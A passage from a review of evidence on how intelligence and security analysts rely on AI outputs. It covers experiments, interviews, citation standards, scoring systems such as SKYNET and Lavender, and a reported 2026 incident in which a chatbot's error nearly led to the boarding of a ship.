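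The 36 participants had 30 minutes to decide whether illegal arms dealers had spread a mysterious disease. Only 16 of the 103 documents were relevant. Every participant received a note from a researcher playing the part of a previous analyst, whose conclusion was only partly correct. Twelve participants received only the note. Another 12 also saw a coverage summary, which showed what share of the documents about each country the previous analyst had opened. The last 12 received the note and a history of the previous analyst's searches and highlighted passages, divided into 11 stages.

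The researchers compared the documents each participant opened with the 15 that the first analyst had opened:

overlap = documents both people opened ÷ documents the first person opened

independence = documents only the second person opened ÷ all documents the second person opened

Someone who opened 30 documents, including nine of the original 15, would have an overlap of 60% (9/15) and an independence of 70% (21/30).

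Overlap did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants with the history had lower independence than those with only the note. They also opened fewer documents (a median of 28.5, compared with 41.5). Some found the history overwhelming, and working out what the first analyst had done took time away from the case. The coverage summary had little measurable effect.

Low independence matters if a second analyst is meant to check the first, because the same documents may mislead both. In this experiment, participants who followed up keywords from the note and opened more new documents generally got a fuller and more accurate picture than those who retraced the first analyst's steps. However, participants chose their own approach, so those who did better may simply have been more skilled at the task.

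Most participants who had the history sounded unsure of their conclusions. Block and colleagues judged this partly from phrases such as "I think" and "I guess". The three groups differed significantly overall, but no two groups differed significantly from each other. Some doubt was reasonable when the first analyst was partly wrong. The researchers also tried to score how well participants recognised the first analyst's errors, but the written answers varied too much to show any effect of the summaries.

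### Reasons, confidence and counterfactuals in cybersecurity

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025), who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four ways of explaining security software's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each classified 16 alerts, four with each type of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had already settled the correct answers.

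The confidence display used bars and shading to show the software's confidence level. The written reasons were two or three sentences leading from an observation to a conclusion. The counterfactual display described what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying different values. The combined display showed a confidence bar and let people open the written reasons.

| Measure | Confidence | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Combined |
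|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their initial decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with the counterfactual and combined displays than with either confidence or written reasons alone. The difference between the two best displays was not significant. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but at these rates, a person working for an hour would get about 153 alerts right and 63 wrong with them, compared with 155 right and 34 wrong with the combined display.

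Counterfactuals took the most effort, perhaps because people used them to test the software's logic. For Tarvik and Osmere, a counterfactual could show an analyst that the telephone match mattered most, while a sentence listing all three matches would not.

Every condition in the experiment included an explanation, so the results cannot show how much each display helped compared with no explanation. Each percentage comes from 96 decisions, so the 17-point gap between the best and worst displays amounts to about 16 decisions. Rajhans also advises caution because of the small sample. The published figures combine the analysts with the students, so they do not show whether the displays ranked in the same order for both groups.

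Two of the paper's measures have misleading names. "Trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about trust, and a higher score does not mean that trust matched the software's accuracy. Rajhans also calls the 23% of changed decisions "justified", but the measure included every change, even any from right to wrong. Overall accuracy is better evidence, although it doesn't show how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

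Rajhans reports that less experienced participants tended to trust written reasons too much, but still recommends such reasons as the main display for junior analysts, with counterfactuals available on request. The evidence suggests making counterfactuals the main display and written reasons available on request, or at least making the counterfactuals hard to miss, because people who already find a paragraph convincing have little incentive to open another panel.

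### Accepting less accuracy in exchange for evidence

In a larger study, *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24 analysts across four continents to learn what security staff want from explanations. Participants were consistently willing to accept outputs from a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They wanted to know the reasons for an alert and its context, not just see a result on a dashboard.

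This preference makes sense if explanations help analysts catch errors. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and gives no explanations, while another is right 80% of the time and explains its outputs. If analysts accept everything from the first system, the second is equally good only if its explanations help them correct half of its errors without leading them to reject correct outputs. If the explanations only persuade analysts to accept whatever the system produces, accuracy is ten percentage points lower. People's stated preferences don't show which of these would happen.

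Staff have limited time to check outputs. Rastogi and colleagues cite figures showing that an average security centre receives 3,832 alerts a day and that staff ignore 62% of them. People in the previous experiment took 4.5 seconds longer with a counterfactual than with written reasons. Over the remaining 1,456 or so alerts, that difference would add nearly two hours of work a day.

Rastogi and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of detail to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. A junior analyst would get a short summary, and a senior one could inspect the model's workings. This would save time, but junior analysts might be unable to see why an alert was wrong. Letting all analysts open the evidence would avoid that problem, even if the first screen stayed short.

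### Comparing the studies

The studies differ so much that their results cannot be averaged, and the largest samples are not the most relevant to intelligence analysis.

| Study | People in the results | Realism | Errors people could encounter | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 146 airport officers | Simulated version of their job | Wrong answers from the software | Ratings, accuracy, time |
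| News search | 23 intelligence analysts | One-hour fictional case | False trails in the articles | Ratings, report grade |
| Phone investigation | 10 intelligence analysts | Case based on a real one, with a researcher operating the software | Unstated search limits | Remarks, pauses |
| CISpaces | 6 intelligence analysts | Video demonstration | None to act on | Opinions |
| Hand-off | 36 students | Half-hour fictional case | Partly wrong earlier conclusion | Documents opened, confidence |
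| Security alerts | 12 security analysts, 12 students | Simulated version of an analyst's job | False alarms | Accuracy, time, workload, trust |
| Security survey | 248 security staff surveyed, 24 interviewed | Questions about their own work | None to act on | Stated preferences |

The phone investigation came closest to an intelligence analyst's work but could not measure accuracy because the case had no certain answer. The face-matching experiment had a correct answer for every pair and a reasonable sample, but officers had both photographs in front of them and needed no other evidence. Neither these experiments nor those with the general public included a false source that agreed with the software.

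An experiment could measure over-reliance by giving analysts a mixture of right and wrong links, including some with genuine citations to copied records, and recording whether they accepted each one. If each analyst judged a single wrong link, detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40% would take about 97 people for each of two displays, or 194 in total. That is about five times the number of intelligence analysts in all these studies combined. Giving each analyst several links would reduce the number of analysts needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

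## Interviews, exercises and analysts' own accounts

Interviews can reach analysts and senior officials who rarely have time for a controlled experiment. They show what people want from a system, where it would fit into their work and what would put them off using it. But interviewers seldom test people on outputs with known answers, so they can't tell whether the displays people ask for would improve their decisions.

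### Explanations for different readers

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has published two studies of the subject through its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta wrote the first, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (December 2022), after consulting people involved in the work. According to a summary by the news site UKAuthority, they thought machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise large amounts of data, but that explanations of such systems tended to concentrate on the mathematics. They wanted developers to tailor the explanations to the reader.

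For Tarvik and Osmere, a data scientist might want the values of m and u, an analyst would want to know where the telephone number came from, and an oversight body might ask what legal authority the agency had to join the two files. It would be hard to give all three equal prominence on one screen.

The study also recommended that analysts help test prototypes and screens, and that agencies standardise the language they use for machine learning. An agreed definition would be especially useful for "confidence", which developers and analysts use differently. Knack described the aim as keeping users' trust at an appropriate level, but it would take an experiment to find out how much technical detail does that.

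### A simulated election crisis

The institute's second study covered the officials who read intelligence as well as the analysts who write it. Over seven months, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024 they also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials talked through their decisions in a simulated election security crisis. The intelligence in the exercise included outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

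The officials questioned these outputs much more than is usual for other intelligence. A few asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and where others had used it before. All were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could follow, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. One official could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert.

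People who produce intelligence reports seem to expect their readers to be less curious. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill or interpretation from the reader. Participants generally agreed that most finished reports need only mention that AI played a part, because the analyst has already allowed for its limitations. One concern was that details about a tool might lead readers to give it too much weight.

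As a compromise, Hughes and colleagues propose keeping the main report readable for everyone and letting officials request a technical annex. In the exercise, officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, while one who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This suggests that the annex would mostly serve officials who already have technical knowledge. The study also proposes a short expert briefing just before an important meeting, which would probably do more for officials who know little about AI, although it too would be optional.

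This was one session in which 16 people heard each other's opinions, so it provides much less evidence than 16 separate tests. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as they get used to AI. A record of correct outputs would be a better reason than familiarity, because people can also get used to an unreliable system.

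### Why officials wanted a second source

With a readable source, unlike an opaque model, an official can ask who saw the event, how that person had access and whether they had a reason to lie. The answers may be unsatisfactory, but the official at least knows the source's weaknesses.

Corroboration can also add a great deal of information. Suppose the classifier's output leaves an even chance that a foreign state made a video, and that a human source would report such an operation 60% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. A report from that source would multiply the odds by 12 and raise the probability from 50% to about 92%.

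This assumes the source is independent of the classifier, but a source can be easy to understand without being independent. A clear report that repeats the classifier's result could reassure analysts more than a second model trained on different data, even though only the second model provides new evidence.

One of the main attractions of AI for the interviewees was its ability to find patterns too large or complex for people to notice. The demand that a readable source support every such pattern would prevent an agency from acting on any that lack one. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking outputs by hand could use up the time that AI saves. The officials' solution was to treat an output as a reason to investigate, but not as sufficient grounds for high-stakes action. This works less well when there is little time to investigate, such as just before an election.

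### Events and causes

The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to work out what caused them. Events are usually easier to check than causes. If software reports that 400 accounts posted the same sentence within a minute, an analyst can look at the posts, and developers can count how often similar reports have been right. But the analyst can only establish that a foreign ministry ordered the posts, or that they changed anyone's vote, by considering what would have happened otherwise, which isn't recorded anywhere.

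*From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, similarly distinguishes descriptions of the present from outputs about the future. Provenance, data quality and calibration can justify trust in a description. They help least with plans, predictions and assessments of an enemy's intent, which nobody can verify in advance and people may still dispute afterwards. For example, a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

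An analyst can largely settle a description such as "Tarvik and Osmere share a telephone number" by checking its provenance, but "Osmere exists to evade sanctions" is a judgment about intent. A display that put 98% beside both statements would suggest that they had been checked in the same way.

The exercise is weak evidence about causes. It used a classifier, which sorts things into categories without explaining them, so the officials' doubts probably reflect their general opinion of AI. AI has also advanced a great deal since January 2024, and officials who now use it every day might be less doubtful.

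### From many metrics to one rating

The 2024 study includes a proposal for simplifying technical information on its way to the reader, which Hughes and colleagues call dimensionality reduction:

1. The analyst receives several measures of the model's performance, such as error rates, along with the origin of the model and its training data.
2. The analyst reduces these to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
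3. The analyst combines accuracy and consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement that goes with the Analytical Confidence Rating.

The second step can already remove the most important figure. In a hypothetical example, software checks 10,000 election videos, catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. The table shows its results when fakes are rare and when they make up half of the collection.

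| | 100 fakes in 10,000 videos | 5,000 fakes in 10,000 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Genuine videos wrongly flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Accuracy over all videos | 95% | 92.5% |
| Flagged videos that are fake (precision) | 15% | 95% |

Accuracy is slightly higher in the first collection, but about 85% of the flags there are wrong. An analyst briefing a minister about one flagged video needs to know the precision for that kind of collection. The proposal lists precision among the measures an analyst should receive, but that information could be lost at the next step.

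The third step combines doubt about a model's accuracy with doubt about its consistency, so models with different weaknesses might both be rated "moderate". Suppose one model was right 70% of the time in each of the last four quarters, while another was right 95% of the time in three quarters and 67% in the fourth, an average of 88%. Both might receive that rating, although the second was more accurate overall and less consistent.

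An analyst should treat the two models differently. If the new case resembles the old ones, the first model supports "likely" on the Yardstick, and the analyst can be fairly sure that the figure will hold. The second supports "highly likely", unless the problem from the bad quarter has recurred. To improve a judgment based on the first model, the analyst needs more evidence about the case, while with the second, the analyst should start by finding out what went wrong that quarter.

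Using one rating for both British scales also creates a risk that analysts will adjust twice for a single weakness in the model. An analyst who sees "moderate" might choose a more cautious likelihood and also lower the analytic confidence. Poor evidence can justify both changes, as in the example of Sylvania and Freedonia, but the analyst has to know what is wrong with the evidence.

Analysts also can't judge a particular case from a rating of the model. Matching software that had been accurate and consistent for years would keep its high rating even when it linked Osmere to Tarvik through a telephone number that another program had copied. Information about source reliability and provenance has to come from the records themselves.

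The proposal is defensible because senior officials have little time, few of them can interpret error rates, and somebody has to simplify the information. The rating would feed into the existing scales without replacing them, and the annex could preserve the details. But Hughes and colleagues also describe the result as "one single dimension" of overall uncertainty for decision-makers, which is hard to reconcile with the two scales that PHIA keeps separate. Analysts could avoid most of this problem by stopping after the second step and adding precision for similar cases. They could then use precision to inform the likelihood and consistency to inform the confidence statement.

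Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for when to tell readers that an analyst had used it. PHIA's 2025 scales still treat likelihood and analytic confidence separately. It is unclear whether PHIA has adopted the single rating or issued the recommended guidance. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, came out before the proposal, so it can't be a response to it.

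### Six analysts describe their work

Asking analysts how they already work is another way to find out what they need. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven experienced analysts in British defence intelligence and used the results from six, because the seventh had a very different job. The analysts' subjects included cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each analyst described a memorable task from start to finish. The researchers then drew a diagram of the decisions involved and asked the analyst to check it.

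The analysts described similar processes. They recognised what kind of problem they had, used intuition to form a partial story, and then questioned that story as they gathered more information. Four of the six described recording their judgments and caveats with an audit trail back to the source reports. Four described assessing hypotheses, formally or informally, including their confidence in a hypothesis, its credibility and its likelihood. Four relied on colleagues to argue against their conclusions.

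If an automated link such as "same firm, 98%" arrives while the analyst is still forming the first story, the analyst may adopt it as the story and start later searches from it. Hughes and colleagues describe this risk as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. None of the six analysts was testing such a system in the interviews, so their accounts can't show how often this would happen.

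Hepenstal and colleagues also consider what analysts would lose if software read reports for them. They imagine a program that extracts names and places from reports and puts them in a database. It would save time, but analysts learn to notice what is odd by reading many ordinary reports. An analyst who has read hundreds of company filings might immediately recognise an address shared by two firms as an agent's, while one who has seen only extracted fields would see only that the firms share an address.

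Losing expertise matters for source attribution because a link to the original document helps only readers who can judge the document. The researchers suggest visual displays that would let analysts keep learning about their subject. However, they inferred the loss of expertise from the interviews, and one person conducted all the interviews and one person analysed them. To measure the loss, researchers could follow new analysts for a year or two and compare those who read full reports with those who mostly use extracts.

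### Incidents in which trust changed

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, used the critical incident technique, asking people to recall specific occasions when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system used for intelligence work. The factors that came up most often were explainability and performance. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so a better explanation alone might not have changed the outcome.

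Other people also affected users' trust, including those who developed the AI and those who used its outputs. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, examined several cases in which the way others interacted with a system affected a user's trust in it, beyond the influence of recommendations and reputation. For example, an analyst might become more cautious after seeing officials copy the software's scores straight into their briefings. A laboratory test of one person using the system alone would miss this effect.

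Involving users in development also affected their trust. This supports the 2022 Turing recommendation to bring analysts into testing. However, trust may rise either because people who help build a system understand its faults better or because they simply like it more.

Analysts' recollections of incidents can miss over-reliance because analysts can describe only the errors they know about, such as a wrong link that made them lose trust in a system. The system may also have been wrong in some incidents where it seemed right. For the same reason, how often analysts mention explainability does not measure how well explanations expose errors.

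### Plans to study uncertainty from foundation models

Most of these interviews took place before language models were common in analysts' work. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes work at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Dreslin and Baweja point out that earlier research has not made clear how analysts use the uncertainty information these models produce, or how it affects analysts' trust and reliance.

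Dreslin and Baweja's July 2025 abstract describes a planned study and reports no findings. They intended to review existing research and then interview analysts from one high-stakes workplace. The analysts would describe the uncertainty they already deal with, look at several model outputs and discuss the uncertainty information shown.

Such interviews could settle some practical questions, including whether analysts read a percentage as a likelihood or as a measure of evidence. Interviews alone cannot measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are the laboratory's larger aim.

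### Practitioners' essays of 2026

Several people who work in or near intelligence published essays in 2026 about how AI is affecting their profession. They argue from experience, mostly without data, but they raise problems that a short experiment could easily miss.

Edmondson (2026), a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that analysts' platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder to maintain deep understanding and restraint. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, one analyst might accept the link between Tarvik and Osmere and publish a clear paragraph within ten minutes, while another spends a day on the filings and reports that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If managers can see only how much each person produced and how quickly, the first analyst looks better, even if the second was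 right.

Over time, such a system would favour people and habits that produce quick, tidy answers. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. That is plausible, since most quick answers may be correct, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a record with few errors would not count against it. An agency could instead look for earlier signs, such as reports mentioning fewer alternative explanations after a new platform arrives, or analysts opening fewer original documents.

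In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) expects analysts to give too much weight to AI text because it sounds authoritative. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, also worries that junior analysts will have fewer of the mentoring conversations that teach them to reason. Among other remedies, Pfaff proposes marking which parts of a product came from AI and describing the prompts behind them.

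Marking machine-written text would help readers check it, but Pfaff argues that AI also influences how analysts frame a problem before they write anything. If a model suggests asking whether two firms are the same, and the analyst then writes every word of the answer, a label on the text would show no AI contribution. Keeping the prompts would reveal some of this influence. Pfaff also recommends audit logs and reviews of AI-derived judgments that led to mistakes, which would provide the evidence on errors that the interviews lack.

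The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* extends the idea of a record by proposing a searchable, auditable log of the analysis in place of a short final document, with AI helping to record each step. The log would include the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed, which finished reports usually omit. This is nearly the opposite of the single rating, because it keeps everything and leaves readers to find what they need. A second analyst could use the log to see whether anyone had considered a company agent. A minister probably would not open it, and if AI wrote the entries, somebody would need to check that they described what the analyst had actually done.

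Martin (2026), a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, starts from the minister's position in *AI and Expertise* and describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. When the analyst also relies on software, the decision-maker is two steps away from the evidence, and the analyst is the last person in a good position to notice a false match.

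### Training analysts to question outputs

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts need to understand AI well enough to question it, but don't need to learn how to build it. Ellison, of the University of Lancashire, proposes three sets of questions, all of which apply to the link between Tarvik and Osmere:

- What can the tool answer, and is that what the decision-maker wants to know?
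- Do its training data resemble the case?
- What does the output represent, and what are its limitations?

Ellison also separates outputs that analysts could in principle have produced themselves from those that depend on patterns they could not have found. Analysts can check a sample of the first kind by hand, but they need to think more about the data and method behind the second kind because they cannot repeat the work.

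People are least likely to ask such questions when an output agrees with what they already believe. Ellison warns that a reassuring result can be due to chance, a flaw in the method or deliberate deception. An analyst who already suspects Osmere may need the training more than one who has never heard of it. Ellison wants analysts to ask these questions themselves rather than leave them to specialists, who may have a financial or professional interest in making a tool look good.

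The case for training is sensible, but the essay does not test a course. Brief lessons in probability have improved people's forecasts, though judging a machine's output is a different skill. A course could also make analysts suspicious of everything. An agency could test the effects of a course by training half of a group first and comparing the two halves on the same mixture of right and wrong links.

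### Preferences and actual decisions

People can be wrong about how they use advice. The National Intelligence University (2023) describes research in which participants reported relying more on an AI system's advice when its recommendations were more explainable, but their decisions showed that they had not. If the researchers had only interviewed the participants, they would have wrongly concluded that explainability increased reliance.

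Even if analysts accurately described how much they relied on a display, their accounts would not show whether that reliance was appropriate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 source links are right. Analysts accept 810 right links and 30 wrong ones with a plain display, compared with 855 right and 60 wrong with a persuasive display. They would have good reason to prefer the persuasive display, which is easier to use and leads them to accept more right links. The 30 extra errors would not affect their opinion unless somebody found them.

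Agencies still depend heavily on opinions because the alternatives are difficult. Dstl's experiments measured speed, correct answers, speech, heart rate and trust, but were less helpful than it had hoped. The military has few people to spare for controlled tests. Analysts also rarely learn what would have happened if they had made a different decision, so there may be no correct answer to compare with theirs. For urgent work, Dstl accepts rougher evaluations that combine numbers with interviews and observation.

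Testing displays on cases with known answers would avoid part of this problem, and analysts' opinions can help researchers choose which displays to test. The National Intelligence University reports one result that supports the layered approach recommended in the Turing studies, in which readers can ask for more detail. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation they received, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Because the benefit came with having a choice, an agency might lose it by fixing the amount of explanation for each grade of staff.

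## Systems in use and recorded failures

Evidence about systems in daily use is patchy because it comes mainly from official rules, leaked documents, court cases and journalism. Interviews with analysts show what they expect from a system, but not how often it misleads them at work.

### Citing AI under ICS 206-01

On 2 December 2024 ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which sets rules for how American agencies cite open-source material and commercial data. It supplements ICD 206, the general rule on endnotes and source descriptions. Federal News Network reported that the new standard replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. According to Pangea Research, the 2024 version was the first with requirements for citing AI, including machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

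The standard helps settle whether the software that linked Tarvik and Osmere counts as a source. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, explains that analysts can now cite an AI system's inferences, judgments or scores, as well as how the system determined them. If the company records came from a public registry or a commercial database, the analyst could therefore cite both the 98% figure and the three records it is based on.

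A guide for practitioners, also called *ICS 206–01*, says a citation for automated output might include the tool, its version, its training data, and its precision and recall. A sample citation from the software company Babel Street reproduces the prompt, which asked for a city's history in a formal tone with citations from *National Geographic*. Including the prompt lets readers see that the analyst steered the answer towards one publication, and would also expose a leading question such as "Why are Tarvik and Osmere the same firm?"

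As with the election videos, a precision figure in an endnote helps only if the test cases resembled the case in the report. A reader who has the prompt and version number may still get a different answer, because a language model can answer one prompt in several ways, so the reader would also need a saved copy of the output. MeriTalk notes that agencies often keep their own products permanently but may keep outside material for a different length of time.

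Analysts must also describe whether a source is credible, and agencies should limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. A retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as to stand-alone open-source reports. Its subject is still public and commercial information, so if a chatbot mixes a shipping database with intercepted messages, the standard covers the database more clearly than the messages.

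FAS lists no later version of ICS 206-01. Jason Barrett, the ODNI official in charge of open-source intelligence, called the standard the first of several necessary updates and expected some people to find it incomplete.

### Proposals to revise ICD 203

FAS still lists the January 2015 edition of ICD 203, which does not mention AI. Its standards apply to an analyst's product whatever tools the analyst used, which is one argument against revising it. Advocates of a revision want it to state who owns an analysis when software has written part of it. They also want AI tools to give analysts access to the underlying sources, identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and show the reasons for an output.

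The requirement on assumptions would be the most useful for Tarvik and Osmere. The 98% depends on the director, telephone number and address having separate origins, and if the display stated this, the analyst would know what to check first. A requirement to show reasons is harder to enforce. Record-linkage software can show the weight of each field because it calculates the score from those weights, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

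In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for investment and policy changes to support a new approach to the whole craft of analysis. He warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete because customers' demands and technology are changing quickly. Faster production would leave less time to check outputs, so a revised ICD 203 would need to specify which checks are mandatory.

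### What agencies have disclosed

Fortune (2024) described an early trial in which a Silicon Valley firm used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The firm found twice as many suspect companies as people working without AI did. Without knowing how many of these leads were correct, nobody can tell whether the extra ones helped.

Thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies have used Osiris, a CIA system that summarises open-source material. Its summaries are annotated, and analysts can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. The annotations give analysts a place to start checking, but they could cite sources that support a claim without being the ones the system relied on to produce it.

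The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite images and maps. In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, then its director, announced that it was distributing intelligence produced entirely by AI, in a standard template marked to show that no human took part. Whitworth did not give an error rate for these products, and a reader who knows only that a machine made one can't tell whether to trust it more or less than a person's work.

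These disclosures describe functions and labels, but they don't show what a typical analyst sees beside a classified output, how often analysts open the sources, or how many outputs are wrong. The ranking members of two House committees have asked for some of the missing information. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they requested a closed briefing in October 2026 on subjects including document retention, contracts with suppliers and cybersecurity. Retention matters because an investigator can't trace an AI error if nobody kept the prompt or the answer.

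### SKYNET

More is publicly known about a few systems that score people, largely because insiders leaked documents or spoke to journalists. In 2015 *The Intercept* published slides from 2012 about SKYNET, an NSA program that searched Pakistani telephone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The program used metadata, such as where a phone travelled and which numbers it called, rather than the content of calls.

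SKYNET's score measured how closely a phone's pattern of use resembled that of known couriers. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was a phone the NSA thought belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A journalist who covers militants may travel to the same places as a courier and call some of the same people.

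The slide about Zaidan listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and, next to that, as an employee of Al Jazeera, so an analyst could see an innocent explanation for the pattern alongside the accusation. The slide did not show the evidence for the claim of membership, so a reader could not tell whether the claim was independent of the phone records.

In the slides' test results, the best version of the program wrongly flagged 0.008% of non-couriers' phones at a threshold that would miss half of the couriers. The records covered about 55 million phones, so that rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers (a hypothetical figure), the program would find 50 of them, and those would make up only about 1% of the phones it flagged.

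The tests used seven known couriers, too few to measure a miss rate reliably. The program could still have been useful for choosing which phones to investigate, since 1% is far better than picking from 55 million at random. The slides do not show what the NSA did with the scores. Some later articles linked SKYNET to drone strikes, but no published document shows that a high score was enough to make someone a target.

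### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

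According to the officers, the military approved wide use of these lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have had no such connection. The actual rate might have been different, because the officers also said commanders moved the threshold to get more or fewer names. Lowering the threshold adds names that are less likely to be correct, so the accuracy of an earlier list is a poor guide to the accuracy of the added names.

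The meaning of "correct" was also uncertain. One officer complained that developers had defined a Hamas operative loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Lavender could then have given such workers high ratings that would have counted as correct under the developers' own labels.

The officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the rating. This check could catch a woman the software had mistaken for a militant, but not a man who shared a militant's name or was using a militant's old phone. The phone error is similar to the one in Osmere's file, where the telephone number was real but did not prove what it seemed to.

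The Israeli military rejected this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database was not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under the military's rules and international law.

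The two accounts of how much checking took place are hard to reconcile. The cross-referencing database the military describes could also produce a rating, but the military's denial that AI identified militants directly contradicts the officers' account. Neither side has published the display, the list of inputs, or the results of the sample, so outsiders can't tell what sources an officer could have opened or whether a score of 90 corresponded to any particular probability.

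### ELITE

ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has a narrower score. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media published details from a user guide for the tool. Officers see possible targets as pins on a map and can open a file on each person, which includes a confidence score for the person's current address. The data come from several sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services.

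The score concerns only whether a person lives at an address. It does not measure whether the file describes the right person, whether that person may legally be deported, or whether officers may enter the building. A hurried reader could take a high score beside someone's photograph as support for any of these.

Officers can also use the scores to choose an area. In an Oregon court case, an ICE officer testified that teams would prefer a place with many pins to a single house where the target had about a 10% chance of living. Suppose three people each have a 60% score at one block of flats. The chance that at least one lives there is 94% if their addresses are independent, but still 60% if they are a family who move together.

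Copied records could also make an address look current after the family has left, and that mistake would harm the current residents. The published material does not show whether ELITE's developers account for copying, or whether people live at 90% of the addresses that score 90.

### The report about the Chinese ship

The most serious reported failure of an AI-assisted intelligence report became public on 18 September 2026 in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, a report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

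Four people told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

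Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

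Many other outlets covered the story, but they relied on CNN's article, so they don't confirm one another any more than three copies of a company filing do. Some details also changed in the copying:

- Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. Ynet places the analyst at Special Operations Command and the original information at the Pacific command.
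- The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error. In the CNN passage that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, officials discovered it and the analyst had written the report.

The table shows what CNN's sources reported and, in the right-hand column, what could have been lost. The right-hand column is inference because nobody has published the prompt, the chatbot's answer or the finished report.

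| Reported step | Information that could have been lost |
|---|---|
| The command held intelligence about the manifest | The reliability of that intelligence, its age, and whether anyone had seen the manifest itself |
| The analyst put it into a chatbot | The wording of the question, and whether it suggested an answer |
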